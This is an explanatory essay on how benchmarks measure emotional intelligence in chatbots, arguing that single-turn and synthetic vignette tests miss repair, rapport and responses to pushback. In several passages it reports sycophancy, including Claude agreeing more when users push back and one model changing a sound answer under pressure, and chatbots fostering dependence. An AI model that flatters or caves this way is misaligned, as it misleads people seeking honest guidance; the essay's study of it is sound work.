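# Why Single-Turn and Synthetic Benchmarks Fail to Measure Emotional Intelligence in Conversational AI

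## What emotional intelligence means for a chatbot

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive emotions, understand them and respond well to them. Psychologists developed the idea to describe people. Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed an influential scientific version in 1990, and a 1995 bestseller by the journalist Daniel Goleman made the phrase famous. Researchers and companies now apply it to chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models, and have written benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules) to measure their emotional intelligence. Applied to a chatbot, the term describes how the program behaves in a conversation and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

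Most of these benchmarks present a written scene about invented people and score a single answer. But people who bring a problem to a chatbot talk about their own lives, usually over several turns (a turn is one message from the person and the chatbot's reply), and they react to the replies.

### How many people bring feelings to chatbots

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional support vary a good deal with the wording of the question, but two surveys of young people in the United States are comparable. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1%, or about 5.4 million nationally, had turned to generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*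 (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the share was 19.2%, or about 8.2 million, by November 2025.

That looks like growth of almost half in nine months, but some of it may come from the questionnaire, which added stress to the list of feelings. The growth also seems to be entirely among occasional users. The share of users who sought such advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% in the spring survey to 42.8% in November. Monthly users therefore made up about 8.6% of all young people in spring (0.131 × 0.655) and 8.2% in November (0.192 × 0.428). The November survey also showed that 63.3% of users had told nobody, so a parent or doctor is seldom able to notice when one of these conversations goes badly.

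Using chatbots for emotional support is less common among adults and falls steeply with age. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots at all (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Use for emotional support ranged from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

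Surveys that ask about a broader range of uses report higher figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of US adult internet users for "significant emotional or social interactions", a looser category than Pew's. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% of 2,028 participants in Britain had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction within a year, but only 4% did so daily. Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* reports a similar 31% for personal and emotional support, but only among regular users.

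Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts conversations instead of people. It examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Many of those requests concerned careers or money, so the figure is only a loose guide to emotional use.

### The ability view and its four branches

Psychologists who regard emotional intelligence as an ability measure it much as they measure reasoning, by setting problems and scoring the answers. Mayer, Salovey and their colleague David Caruso built the best-known test of this kind, the MSCEIT, around four branches. Each has a rough equivalent in a chatbot's behaviour:

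- Perceiving emotion means noticing that it is there. Someone writes "It's fine, I didn't really want the promotion", and the reply picks up the disappointment.
- Using emotion means letting it help with thinking, for example by choosing a task that suits one's mood. A chatbot has no mood to draw on as far as anyone can tell, so the nearest equivalent is fitting its help to the person's state. Somebody panicking at midnight before a deadline gets one next step and not a twelve-point plan.
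- Understanding emotion means knowing what causes feelings and how they mix and change. A man whose father has died after a long illness says he feels relieved, then ashamed of it, and the reply makes sense of both.
- Managing emotion means influencing feelings, one's own or someone else's, to good effect. A woman wants help with a furious message to her sister, and the chatbot helps her say what hurt while suggesting that she send it in the morning.

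Trait emotional intelligence is people's account of how they usually handle feelings, collected by questionnaire. When a chatbot fills in such a questionnaire, its answers show only what it writes about itself.

Even for people, the ability view has trouble defining correct answers, because no independent fact settles, for example, how much sadness a photographed face expresses. The MSCEIT therefore awards marks for agreement with either a large sample of earlier test-takers or a panel of 21 emotion researchers. Under the first method, no question can have a correct answer that only an unusually perceptive minority gives, because the majority's answer is correct by definition. Anyone who writes a test for chatbots has the same difficulty establishing the right answers.

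### Sensing, explaining, responding and adapting

Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025), in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, set feeling aside and define emotional intelligence only by the part it plays in an interaction. On this account, a chatbot is emotionally intelligent to the degree that it can sense emotional cues, explain why someone might feel as they do, respond in an empathic, specific and safe way, and adapt to the person and their culture over time. Sensing and explaining correspond fairly well to the branches of perceiving and understanding emotion, and responding and adapting cover much of managing it. The branch of using emotion has no obvious counterpart, as one would expect of a system with no feelings to use.

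Their account also includes a moral condition. Someone who reads other people's feelings in order to cheat them is, on this view, less emotionally intelligent than someone who uses the same skill for mutual benefit. A chatbot that encourages a sad user to lean on it and neglect other people falls short for the same reason. One could object that this confuses an ability with its use, since a con artist may read a victim superbly. The con artist would get full marks on a test of perception alone but not on one modeled on Parks and colleagues' account, so two tests can rank the same chatbots differently without either being wrong.

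Parks and colleagues argue that several of the relevant skills appear only over multiple turns: repairing a misstep, maintaining rapport, responding to escalation, and helping someone calm down. Their reasoning draws partly on appraisal theories in psychology, which describe an emotion as a process. A person keeps judging what events, including a chatbot's replies, mean for their goals and how much control they have, and the feeling changes as those judgments change.

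Repair is the clearest example of a skill that a single-turn test can't measure. Suppose a woman mentions a miscarriage, the chatbot answers with medical facts, and she writes "never mind". The chatbot's next message either repairs the misstep or fails to. A test that stops after the medical facts can record the misstep but can't score the repair. Rapport also takes several turns to assess, because the chatbot's sixth reply has to fit what the person disclosed in their second message.

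This much follows from what the words mean, without any experiment. How much it matters in practice is an empirical question, and the paper is a position paper that reviews theories and existing benchmarks without testing any chatbot. If chatbots that write good single replies were nearly always good at repair too, a short test could replace a long one. Inflection AI, the company behind the supportive chatbot Pi, funded the paper and stands to gain from tests that reward sustained rapport. That is a reason to examine the recommendations closely, though the argument about repair doesn't depend on who funded it.

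The recommendations take the form of twelve criteria for judging a test. Five concern its content:

- interactional depth, meaning dialogues of several turns that adapt to the replies
- ecological validity, meaning scenes that resemble life because they come from real conversations, clinical transcripts or knowledgeable experts
- multimodality, meaning voice and face as well as text
- coverage of different cultures and languages
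- coverage of all the branches of emotional intelligence, and not perception alone

Four more deal with scoring. Unsafe replies should fail automatically, users should rate the empathy and helpfulness they experienced, the people who label emotions should report how much they agree with each other, and subscores should show where a chatbot goes wrong. The remaining three are expert involvement at every stage, up-to-date models, and open data and code.

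Some of these conflict. Real conversations about distress are private, so a test with high ecological validity will often be hard to publish, and Parks and colleagues concede that full publication makes a test easier to game. They do address a different conflict, between average quality and safety, by proposing two separate results: a pass mark that a chatbot must reach before anyone deploys it in a given role, and a graded profile of its strengths. Suppose a chatbot handles 95 out of 100 conversations well but mishandles the only five in which someone mentions suicide. Nobody should release it as a counsellor, even though its average is 95%.

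### Knowing a good response and giving one

A chatbot may well pick the right answer when asked which of four replies would best comfort a grieving friend. The question already establishes that the friend is grieving and that comfort is wanted, but in a conversation the chatbot has to work these things out itself. For example, a woman might ask how to cancel a phone contract and mention in passing that it was her husband's. The chatbot has to notice that she may be grieving, judge whether she wants to talk about it, write a reply, and then respond to her reaction.

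Users can also put pressure on a chatbot by pushing back during a conversation, and Anthropic has some evidence of the effect. It checked its sample of guidance conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where the person did not push back against its view and 18% of those where they did. In one example, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. One Claude model changed its answer when the user pushed back, while a later model maintained that the texts themselves were not clingy and pointed to the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier. Testing the models on the texts alone would probably not have revealed that difference.

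This comparison is only suggestive. People may push back more in conversations where Claude would be sycophantic anyway. Relationship advice, for example, drew more pushback than other topics and had a sycophancy rate of 25%. A Claude model also did the grading, and the sample did not include users of other chatbots. Still, the doubled rate is roughly what we would expect if knowing the frank answer and sticking to it are partly separate skills. Knowledge tests would still have some value in that case. A chatbot that cannot tell comfort from dismissal on a test is unlikely to do so in conversation, so a bad score is more informative than a good one.

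### The four choices behind every test

Anyone who builds a test of emotional intelligence has to decide where the material comes from, how many turns to score, who supplies the reference answer (the one that counts as correct), and who does the grading.

Test material can come from real exchanges, or it can be synthetic, meaning that people or a language model wrote it for the test. A common synthetic form is the vignette, a short scene about invented people followed by questions. A prompt may contain a long written dialogue and still call for only one answer, so it is easy to misread how many turns a test scores. For example, EQ-Bench asks models to rate the strength of characters' emotions, and Parks and colleagues describe it as "essentially single shot" despite its multi-turn dialogues.

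A reference answer can be a first-party label, which is the participant's own report of what they felt or wanted, or a third-party label, which is the judgement of a person or model outside the exchange. In the phone contract example, an outsider might well write down "grief" while the widow reports that she was mainly irritated with the phone company. The grader can be a formula, a human rater or a model judge, which is a language model that scores replies or picks the better of two.

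Four tests differ in the material they use. EQ-Bench uses written scenes. EmpatheticDialogues is a collection of short conversations between paid workers. EIBench uses a language model to simulate the user. AttuneBench replays real conversations. The model being tested reads each one turn by turn and makes predictions, but it cannot change what the person says next.

| Test | Material | What it scores | Source of the reference answer | Grader |
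|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench (original version) | Dialogues by GPT-4 | One set of ratings per dialogue | The test's author | A formula |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Chats that paid workers held for the dataset | One reply at a time | The human listener's actual reply | Text-similarity measures and human raters |
| EIBench | Chats with a simulated user | A conversation of several turns | The designers' scoring criteria | A model judge |
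| AttuneBench | Recorded conversations with real participants | Predictions at successive turns | The participants | Comparison with the participants' labels |

It is hard to build a test in which a real person reacts to what the chatbot writes. A simulated user can react to any reply but isn't a person. A replay uses a real person's conversation, but that person's next message is already fixed, whatever the chatbot writes.

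### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when nothing relevant has changed, for instance on a second run or with a different but equally competent grader. If a chatbot scores 71, 64 and 78 on three runs of the same test, a rival's single score of 74 is almost no evidence of which one is better. A reliable test can still fail to measure what it should, as a bathroom scale does if it shows 70 kilograms for everyone.

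A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. A set of vignettes might instead measure reading comprehension, or skill at guessing what the question-writer had in mind. Parks and colleagues similarly argue that text-only tests measure competence with emotional language rather than emotional competence in general.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what happens outside the test. Even an established test can lack it. Hallvard Føllesdal compared the MSCEIT results of 111 business leaders with their employees' descriptions of them, and found no correlation with empathy, the ability to motivate or effectiveness as a leader. For a chatbot, a valid score would predict outcomes such as whether people feel better some weeks later and whether they cope better with a quarrel or bereavement. Their approval at the time is a weaker guide. In the November survey,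 91.7% of the young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but McBain and colleagues caution that the rating may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of their advice.

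## Scoring answers about written scenes

Some vignettes are easy to score because almost everyone would agree on the answer. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a plain-language summary of research on chatbots, gives an example in which Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels afraid. The possible causes are that Alex forgot the office keys, heard laughter, saw a dog barking behind a fence, or heard footsteps in a dark alley. The correct answer is the footsteps. But a test made only of such questions would be too easy to separate good chatbots from mediocre ones, and people start to disagree about the answers when the scenes get harder.

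### Where the correct answers come from

Both of the MSCEIT's answer keys, the majority's and the experts', give partial credit. For example, under the majority key, an answer that 75% of earlier test-takers chose earns 0.75 (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, 2014). Under the expert key, an answer that 81% of the panel chose earns 0.81 (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, 2025).

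The choice of scoring key could change an answer's score a great deal. Suppose a scene describes a woman whose domineering mother has just moved abroad. If 70% of ordinary test-takers say she feels sad and 20% say relieved, while 81% of experts say relieved, then "relieved" earns 0.20 under the test-takers' key and 0.81 under the experts' key.

In practice such splits are uncommon. When Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0*, compared the panel with 2,112 other people, the two groups endorsed many of the same answers, although the experts agreed more among themselves. Fiori and colleagues gave the test to 729 people in Belgium and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the two keys for the test's main parts. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

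Because the experts confirm common sense, the expert key is hardly better than the majority key at picking out unusually perceptive people. Fiori and colleagues found that the most able test-takers often chose a different answer from the one the experts preferred, and that most questions were too easy to tell able people apart. On 43 of the 50 questions about emotions in faces and pictures, the most common response was that the emotion was absent, so a person could do well by giving that answer throughout.

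The best response also depends on what someone wants. Fiori and colleagues give the example of an employee who hides their anger when a supervisor criticises them. This helps the employee stay on good terms with the supervisor but is bad for their self-esteem. A panel cannot determine which goal matters more to a character described in only three sentences.

Some test designers instead derive the answers from a psychological theory. Mayer and colleagues point out that experts may reject the theory, and that even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly. For the revised MSCEIT, published in 2025, they gave a panel of eight psychologists manuals summarising the research. The panel marked every option in 159 questions, discussed its disagreements and discarded six questions that had no clear answer. This is probably the most careful of these procedures, but it removes the situations in which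 experts can't agree on what someone feels or should do, and real conversations contain many of them.

An expert answer key can also be contentious. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes FACET, a test for chatbots. In one scene, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the day before the wedding the bride asks him whether he noticed anything. A chatbot gets the mark for advising her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. It gets nothing for suggesting that she raise her concerns with the groom, though many sensible people would choose that answer.

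The easiest method is for the test's author to write the answers, as in EQ-Bench. With any method, the characters are fictional, so nobody can ask them what they felt.

### Chatbots on tests made for people

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of chatbots with people on such tests. The researchers gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

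| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Pick the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Pick the emotion a character most likely feels, or its cause | A theory of how events produce emotions | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Pick the two emotions that a longer scene portrays | Research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
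| GECo Regulation | Pick the two thoughts you would have in a setback at work | Research on healthy and unhealthy coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Pick what you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | A theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

The human figures come from the studies in which psychologists first validated each test. Their samples ranged from 112 to 200 people, many of them students, so the results don't compare chatbots with the general public under equal conditions.

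Memorising questions could have helped the chatbots, since the full question lists of the first three tests are online, but it probably doesn't explain their whole lead. They led by 30 points on the GECo Regulation test, whose questions are restricted by copyright, compared with 18 to 26 points on the first three.

The wording of the questions may explain some of that wider lead. Both GECo tests ask people what they would think or do, rather than what would be best. In one example, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. You can blame yourself, accept that bosses are never fully satisfied, think of the client's praise, or decide that the boss is always unfair and consider quitting. Accepting the complaint and thinking of the client's praise are the healthy choices. A person who would dwell on the boss's unfairness might honestly say so and lose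 marks. A chatbot has no such habits to report, so part of the gap may reflect people's honesty.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to manage them. That seems right, and it was already true of models now well out of date. The researchers also suggest that chatbots could perform at their best in every interaction because mood and fatigue don't affect them, but the data don't support that much. Ten runs of the same multiple-choice questions show that the chatbots answered those questions consistently, whereas Anthropic found that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where the user pushed back.

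In the second half of the study, Schlegel and colleagues examined whether a chatbot can write such tests. ChatGPT-4 wrote a new version of each one, and 467 people in five groups each took both versions of one test. Average scores were 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT's versions, and the researchers called the difficulty statistically equivalent.

Large differences between individual tests cancel out in the averages. On the STEM, people scored 69% on a short form of the original and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was so easy that it could not distinguish between most of them. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on ChatGPT's version. Difficulty was also the only property on which the two sets of tests were shown to be equivalent. ChatGPT's scenes were slightly less varied, and its tests may have correlated less strongly with other tests of emotional intelligence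 (an average of 0.24, against 0.32 for the originals), though the study was too small to be sure. Schlegel and colleagues sensibly recommend using ChatGPT to write a first draft of the questions and then running the usual trials with people.

### How EQ-Bench turns ratings into a score

Multiple-choice scoring gives a nearly right answer no more credit than a badly wrong one. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) uses a finer scale. Each of its 60 questions presents a short dialogue and four emotions, and the model rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a character feels each emotion at the end of the dialogue.

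In the published example, an artist called Cecilia confronts Brandon, a critic, over the harm that his reviews do. He is unrepentant, and she accuses him of dissecting art like a corpse. How offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive does Brandon feel? Suppose a model answers 6, 0, 7 and 7. The scoring then takes three steps:

1. Rescale the ratings so that they add up to 10. These add up to 20, so each is halved, giving 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5.
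2. Find the distance of each rating from the reference answer, ignoring whether it is too high or too low, and add up the distances.
3. Subtract the total from 10.

| Emotion | Model's rating | Rescaled | Paech's reference | Distance | Alternative reference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Empathetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
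| Dismissive | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

With Paech's reference, the answer earns 10 − 4 = 6. Paech thinks Brandon is barely offended, but a reader could reasonably think that a critic who hears that he shatters lives would be stung and would hide it behind his professional manner. If that reader had written the reference as 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5, the same answer would have earned 10.

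The choice of reference can also change which of two models scores higher. If a second model answered 1, 0, 4 and 5, it would win by 10 to 6 with Paech's reference and lose by 6 to 10 with the alternative. Over 60 questions, random disagreements between references would largely cancel out, but a consistent difference in outlook would not, for instance if one author generally took people's composure at face value and another generally looked for hurt beneath it.

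The rescaling also removes the overall intensity of the ratings. A model that rates Brandon 1 for offended and 0 for everything else gets the same score as one that rates him 10 for offended and 0 for everything else, because both sets of ratings become 10, 0, 0 and 0. Paech did this deliberately, since nobody can say whether a given annoyance is a 5 or a 7. But a chatbot should respond differently to mild irritation and fury, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish them.

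The design is otherwise neat. Paech chose 10 as the starting number so that random answers would average about 0, and no human or model judge has to interpret the answers. The model being tested also criticises and revises its first ratings, and its final score is the better of the two overall results.

The best model in the original results, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 62.5 out of 100, or roughly 6 per question, about as good as the answer worked through above. Later versions of EQ-Bench work differently, but one of Paech's warnings still applies. He expected that as models improved, differences in their scores would increasingly reflect differences in how they interpreted the questions. The top-scoring model may simply be the one that interprets people most like the test's author does.

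### What a correlation of 0.97 can mean

Paech compared EQ-Bench with MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and found a correlation of 0.97 between models' scores on the two. Differences in MMLU scores therefore statistically account for about 94% (0.97 squared) of the variation in EQ-Bench scores.

Paech considered this a success because he had listed agreement with general tests among the qualities of a good benchmark. He argues that working out what people feel in a tense scene takes the same understanding and reasoning as other hard problems, so 60 questions about emotion can stand in for thousands on other subjects. EQ-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two replies people prefer, so they at least tracked something users noticed.

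A sceptic would say that a test of emotional understanding that ranks models almost exactly as a knowledge test does may not separate emotional understanding from general ability. If it measures general ability, someone choosing a chatbot for bereaved customers learns little from it beyond what they could learn from MMLU scores.

The number is compatible with both readings, partly because the models differed so much. Paech's paper lists scores on both tests for 16 models, from a weak early one that scored 27 on MMLU to a version of GPT-4 that scored 86.4. Across such a range, scores on almost any two sensible tests will be correlated. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 3 to 15 in the same way, although measuring a child's height doesn't test their vocabulary.

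EQ-Bench and MMLU agree much less closely among models with similar EQ-Bench scores. Five of the 16 models scored between 49 and 53 on EQ-Bench, but their MMLU scores ranged from 63 to 78.5. Something other than general knowledge affects their EQ-Bench scores, and it could be emotional skill, the benchmark author's taste in answers, or noise. Finding out would require models of similar general ability and independent evidence of how well each handles emotion.

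SECEU, a test that Xuena Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2023, was the natural place to look for such evidence. In it, the model reads about a situation and divides 10 points among four emotions that the person might feel. Psychologists normally expect scores on a test to correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of something else. But EQ-Bench scores correlated only weakly with those on SECEU, which has similar questions, and almost perfectly with those on a test of general knowledge.

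Paech attributes this to flaws in SECEU, and makes four criticisms:

- The reference answers are averages of what ordinary people said, which may prevent the test from recognising anything much better than average.
- The situations may be too simple.
- Having to divide exactly 10 points traps models that write their answer from left to right. One that gives 6 and 3 to the first two emotions has a single point left, whatever it then concludes about the others.
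- All four emotions are plausible, so their correct order is unclear.

His evidence is fairly persuasive. Curie, a small, early OpenAI model, scored above the human average on SECEU and within 2.6% of the far more capable GPT-3.5. On EQ-Bench, its answers were hardly better than random.

SECEU's flaws don't make EQ-Bench valid. EQ-Bench replaces SECEU's crowd with the opinion of its creator, Paech, who lacked the resources to give his questions to a group of people for comparison. He proposed giving the same models established human tests to see whether the results agreed with his, which would have been a better check than MMLU.

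When Sahand Sabour and colleagues published EmoBench in 2024, many tests only required a model to name the emotion in a piece of text. EmoBench added questions, written by hand, that also require reasoning about emotions, which makes it a harder test, though it still tests knowledge.

### Recognising a feeling and replying to it

Two papers from 2026 examine whether recognition and response are separate skills. The first, *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026), used transcripts of people talking on YouTube, for example about books they had read. Five models removed the emotion from each passage and then rewrote it to convey a specified one, such as joy or disgust. Human annotators judged which emotion came across in 277 rewritten passages per model. The models also had to identify the emotions in the original and rewritten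 passages.

Measures of recognition and self-consistency correlated at an average of 0.95 with each other, but only 0.73 with the quality of the rewriting. Jafari and colleagues conclude that understanding an emotion and expressing it need separate tests.

They may be right, but five models are too few to show it. With that sample, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98, which includes the 0.95 they contrast it with. GPT-4.1 also came first on every measure. And making a book review sound joyful is very different from answering someone in distress, where the right tone usually differs from the tone of the message.

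FACET is more directly relevant to chatbots. Nine models answered questions with fixed answers, such as which of 62 emotions a speaker feels, and wrote replies to people describing their troubles. Lv and colleagues compared those replies in pairs and turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

| Model | Accuracy in Chinese | Rank for replies in Chinese | Accuracy in English | Rank for replies in English |
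|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 9th of 9 | 53.8% | 8th of 9 |
| Kimi-k2 | 51.8% | 2nd of 9 | 46.9% | 1st of 9 |

GPT-5 was among the best models at answering the questions and among the worst at writing replies, while Kimi-k2 was nearly the reverse. In English, GPT-5's replies beat Kimi-k2's in only 1.4% of comparisons, excluding draws. These two models are an extreme case, but there is no clear relationship across all nine models either. Based on the published averages for Chinese, their ranks for accuracy and for replies have a correlation of about −0.3, which is weak for so small a group.

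In one example, a woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao, a Chinese model, recognized that it hurt because he remembered someone else's occasion and forgot hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

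GPT-5 presumably recognised that she was hurt, but its reply scored lower because of its style. FACET rewards colloquial language and penalises lists and formal structure. Those preferences are reasonable for a late-night message about a marriage, but they mean that some of the gap between recognition and response is a difference in writing style. A user who wanted a plan might have preferred GPT-5's reply. The accuracy figures also depend on exact matches with the expert label, so a model that calls a junior employee's reaction "grievance" gets no credit if the label is "dissatisfaction".

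Even with those reservations, FACET is hard to reconcile with the idea that one general ability explains everything. Lv and colleagues state that emotional skills "do not scale uniformly with general intelligence or model size". That doesn't contradict Paech's 0.97, which came from recognition questions alone and from models of very unequal strength. Among strong models, Lv and colleagues found that a model's rank on the questions barely predicted how good its replies would be compared with other models' replies. Anyone planning to deploy a chatbot should therefore score its replies.

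### What invented material changes

Scenes written for a test differ from real conversations in tone as well as in having invented characters. Paech found that GPT-4's dialogues lacked emotional nuance and resolved predictably unless he told it to depict conflict or tension. He therefore asked for conflict every time and varied the location, situation and literary style. The resulting questions were usable, but every scene was charged, with people saying things like "You dissect it like a cold, lifeless body on an autopsy table." Someone who types "it's fine" and changes the subject would be out of place in these scenes. Paech suggested that human writers could improve the dialogues and remove a possible source of bias, since GPT-4 was also one of the models he was testing.

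In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) measured how generated conversation differs from real conversation. They recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25, who exchanged messages in pairs for 21 days. Each person had two partners, which produced ten long conversations. They compared these with LoCoMo, a collection of similarly long dialogues in which language models play both people.

The human conversations contained a wider range of emotions, and their speakers differed more from one another than the models' characters did. The models' characters also showed what Lee and colleagues call excessive empathy, and they tended to be intimate from the start, whereas the real pairs grew closer over time. In the paper's example of a failed job interview, the generated candidate is hopeful about the next one, and the friend is glad to see such a positive attitude. In the human version, the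 candidate is "so bummed", and the friend says that it sucks.

The real messages were also messier, full of typos and slang. People sent 2.3 messages in a row on average, and one reply took almost 28 hours. Written scenes seldom include long silences, though in a real exchange a silence may be the best clue that something is wrong.

REALTALK has limits as a standard of comparison. The participants were paid, were told to send at least 50 messages a day, and mostly made friendly small talk with each other, not with a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini scored the empathy, and smaller language models trained on Twitter posts labelled the emotions, so some of the differences could come from how those models process slang. Still, the finding about emotional range fits Paech's experience with GPT-4, which is some reason to believe it.

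Scenes written by models may be easy for other models to read if the feelings in them are tidy and plainly stated. No study here tests that for emotion, but Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested something similar for reading comprehension. They had language models write new versions of two datasets, one about negation and one about quantities, and compared them with the human-written originals. The generated questions often met the original guidelines and cost a fraction as much, but they were easier for language models to answer.

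This may carry over to emotional scenes, but that is a guess. Schlegel and colleagues found that test questions written by ChatGPT were, on average, as hard for people as the originals. They didn't compare how hard the two versions were for chatbots, so their study doesn't rule it out. Anyone who generates vignettes with a model should check the difficulty for both people and chatbots, ideally using chatbots from a different company than the one whose model wrote the scenes.

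### The case for vignettes

Despite these faults, vignettes have advantages over tests with live users. They are quick and cheap to run. A run of EQ-Bench took under ten minutes for OpenAI's models in 2023, so a developer could test every new version of a chatbot, and a student with no budget could check the developer's figures. The results are also repeatable. A model's score varied between runs by about 3% of its value on average, or a little under 2 points for a model that scores 60. Every model also faces the same scene, which is impossible to arrange in live conversations.

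That control allows small experiments. For the scene in which a woman cancels her husband's phone contract, a tester can write one version with "my husband's", one with "my late husband's" and one with "my ex-husband's", and see how plain the clue has to be before the chatbot responds to it. Nobody could arrange for three real customers to differ only in that phrase.

Invented scenes also reveal no one's private information, so designers can publish them for others to inspect. If companies then train new models on the published questions, replacing them with new scenes, which are easy to write, partly solves the problem, provided someone checks how difficult the new scenes are.

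The best argument for written scenes may be that they can cover rare and dangerous situations, where it would be irresponsible to wait for enough real emergencies to test a model. FACET includes 60 vignettes in which a model must rate a person's suicide risk on a five-level scale. One describes a 15-year-old who sobs at night, has written a note asking whether anyone would care if he disappeared, and has a small knife, but who still does well at school and has just invited classmates to play basketball. In Chinese, the models' accuracy on these vignettes ranged from 34% to 77%. Several models also overestimated the danger when the signs conflicted, for example when someone complained about work but was looking forward to a holiday.

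Vignettes can still be defended as tests of knowledge a chatbot needs. Schlegel and colleagues describe accurate reasoning about emotions as a prerequisite for a chatbot to come across as emotionally intelligent. They don't say it is sufficient, and they note that natural conversation is more ambiguous than their tests.

In FACET, Kimi-k2 wrote some of the best replies despite mediocre recognition scores, which counts against a strong version of this claim. The results still fit a weaker version, in which a chatbot needs some basic level of recognition but not the ability to choose correctly between 62 labels. If that is right, a vignette test works better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank chatbots.

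Where to set that minimum depends on the answer key. Vignettes are cheap enough that a designer can ask a second person or panel to write a complete key without seeing the first, then score the models' existing answers against both. If a chatbot passes under one key and fails under the other, the designer should examine the scenes where the keys disagree before attributing the failure to the chatbot.

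## Testing one reply or a whole conversation

A vignette test scores one answer at a time, even if its answer key is faultless. A longer test is the natural remedy, but designers use "multi-turn" for several kinds of test, some of which reveal little more than a single question does about how a chatbot treats someone who reacts to it.

### Four formats that are easy to confuse

- **Dialogue in a prompt.** The model gives one answer to a whole conversation, as in the original EQ-Bench. The answer may be a rating, a label or the next reply.
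- **Scripted turns.** The tester writes the person's messages in advance and sends them one by one. The model's replies stay in the conversation, but the next message is the same whatever the model writes.
- **Replay.** The model makes predictions at each turn of a recorded conversation, as in AttuneBench. Any mistakes in the recording are somebody else's.
- **Live exchange.** A person, or a language model playing one, reads each reply and responds to it.

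| Format | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue in a prompt | Whether the model can read a mood from the history and write a fitting next message | What the person does with that message |
| Scripted turns | Whether the model remembers details and keeps its position under repeated pressure | Whether its questions and apologies work, since nobody answers them |
| Replay | Whether the model follows a real person's changes of mood | Whether it would act on what it noticed |
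| Live exchange | Whether the model repairs its own mistakes and paces its help | How two models compare on exactly the same conversation |

Scripts work best when the person would say much the same thing whatever the chatbot replies. Someone convinced that a friend's silence proves she hates him may well insist on it five times, and a script can show whether the chatbot eventually gives in. Scripts work badly when the right reply is a question, because the next scripted message won't answer it.

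### Two ways of grading single replies

A single-turn test can still come from a collection of real conversations. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, which appeared in its final form in 2019. One paid worker described a personal situation linked to one of 32 emotions, and a second worker inferred the feeling and replied. According to *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020), the dataset has 24,856 conversations, none longer than eight messages.

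Researchers commonly give a model the conversation so far and compare its next message with the one the human listener wrote. In *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020), the conversation so far averaged 2.1 messages, so the model was usually writing the first or second reply, and the speaker never saw what it wrote.

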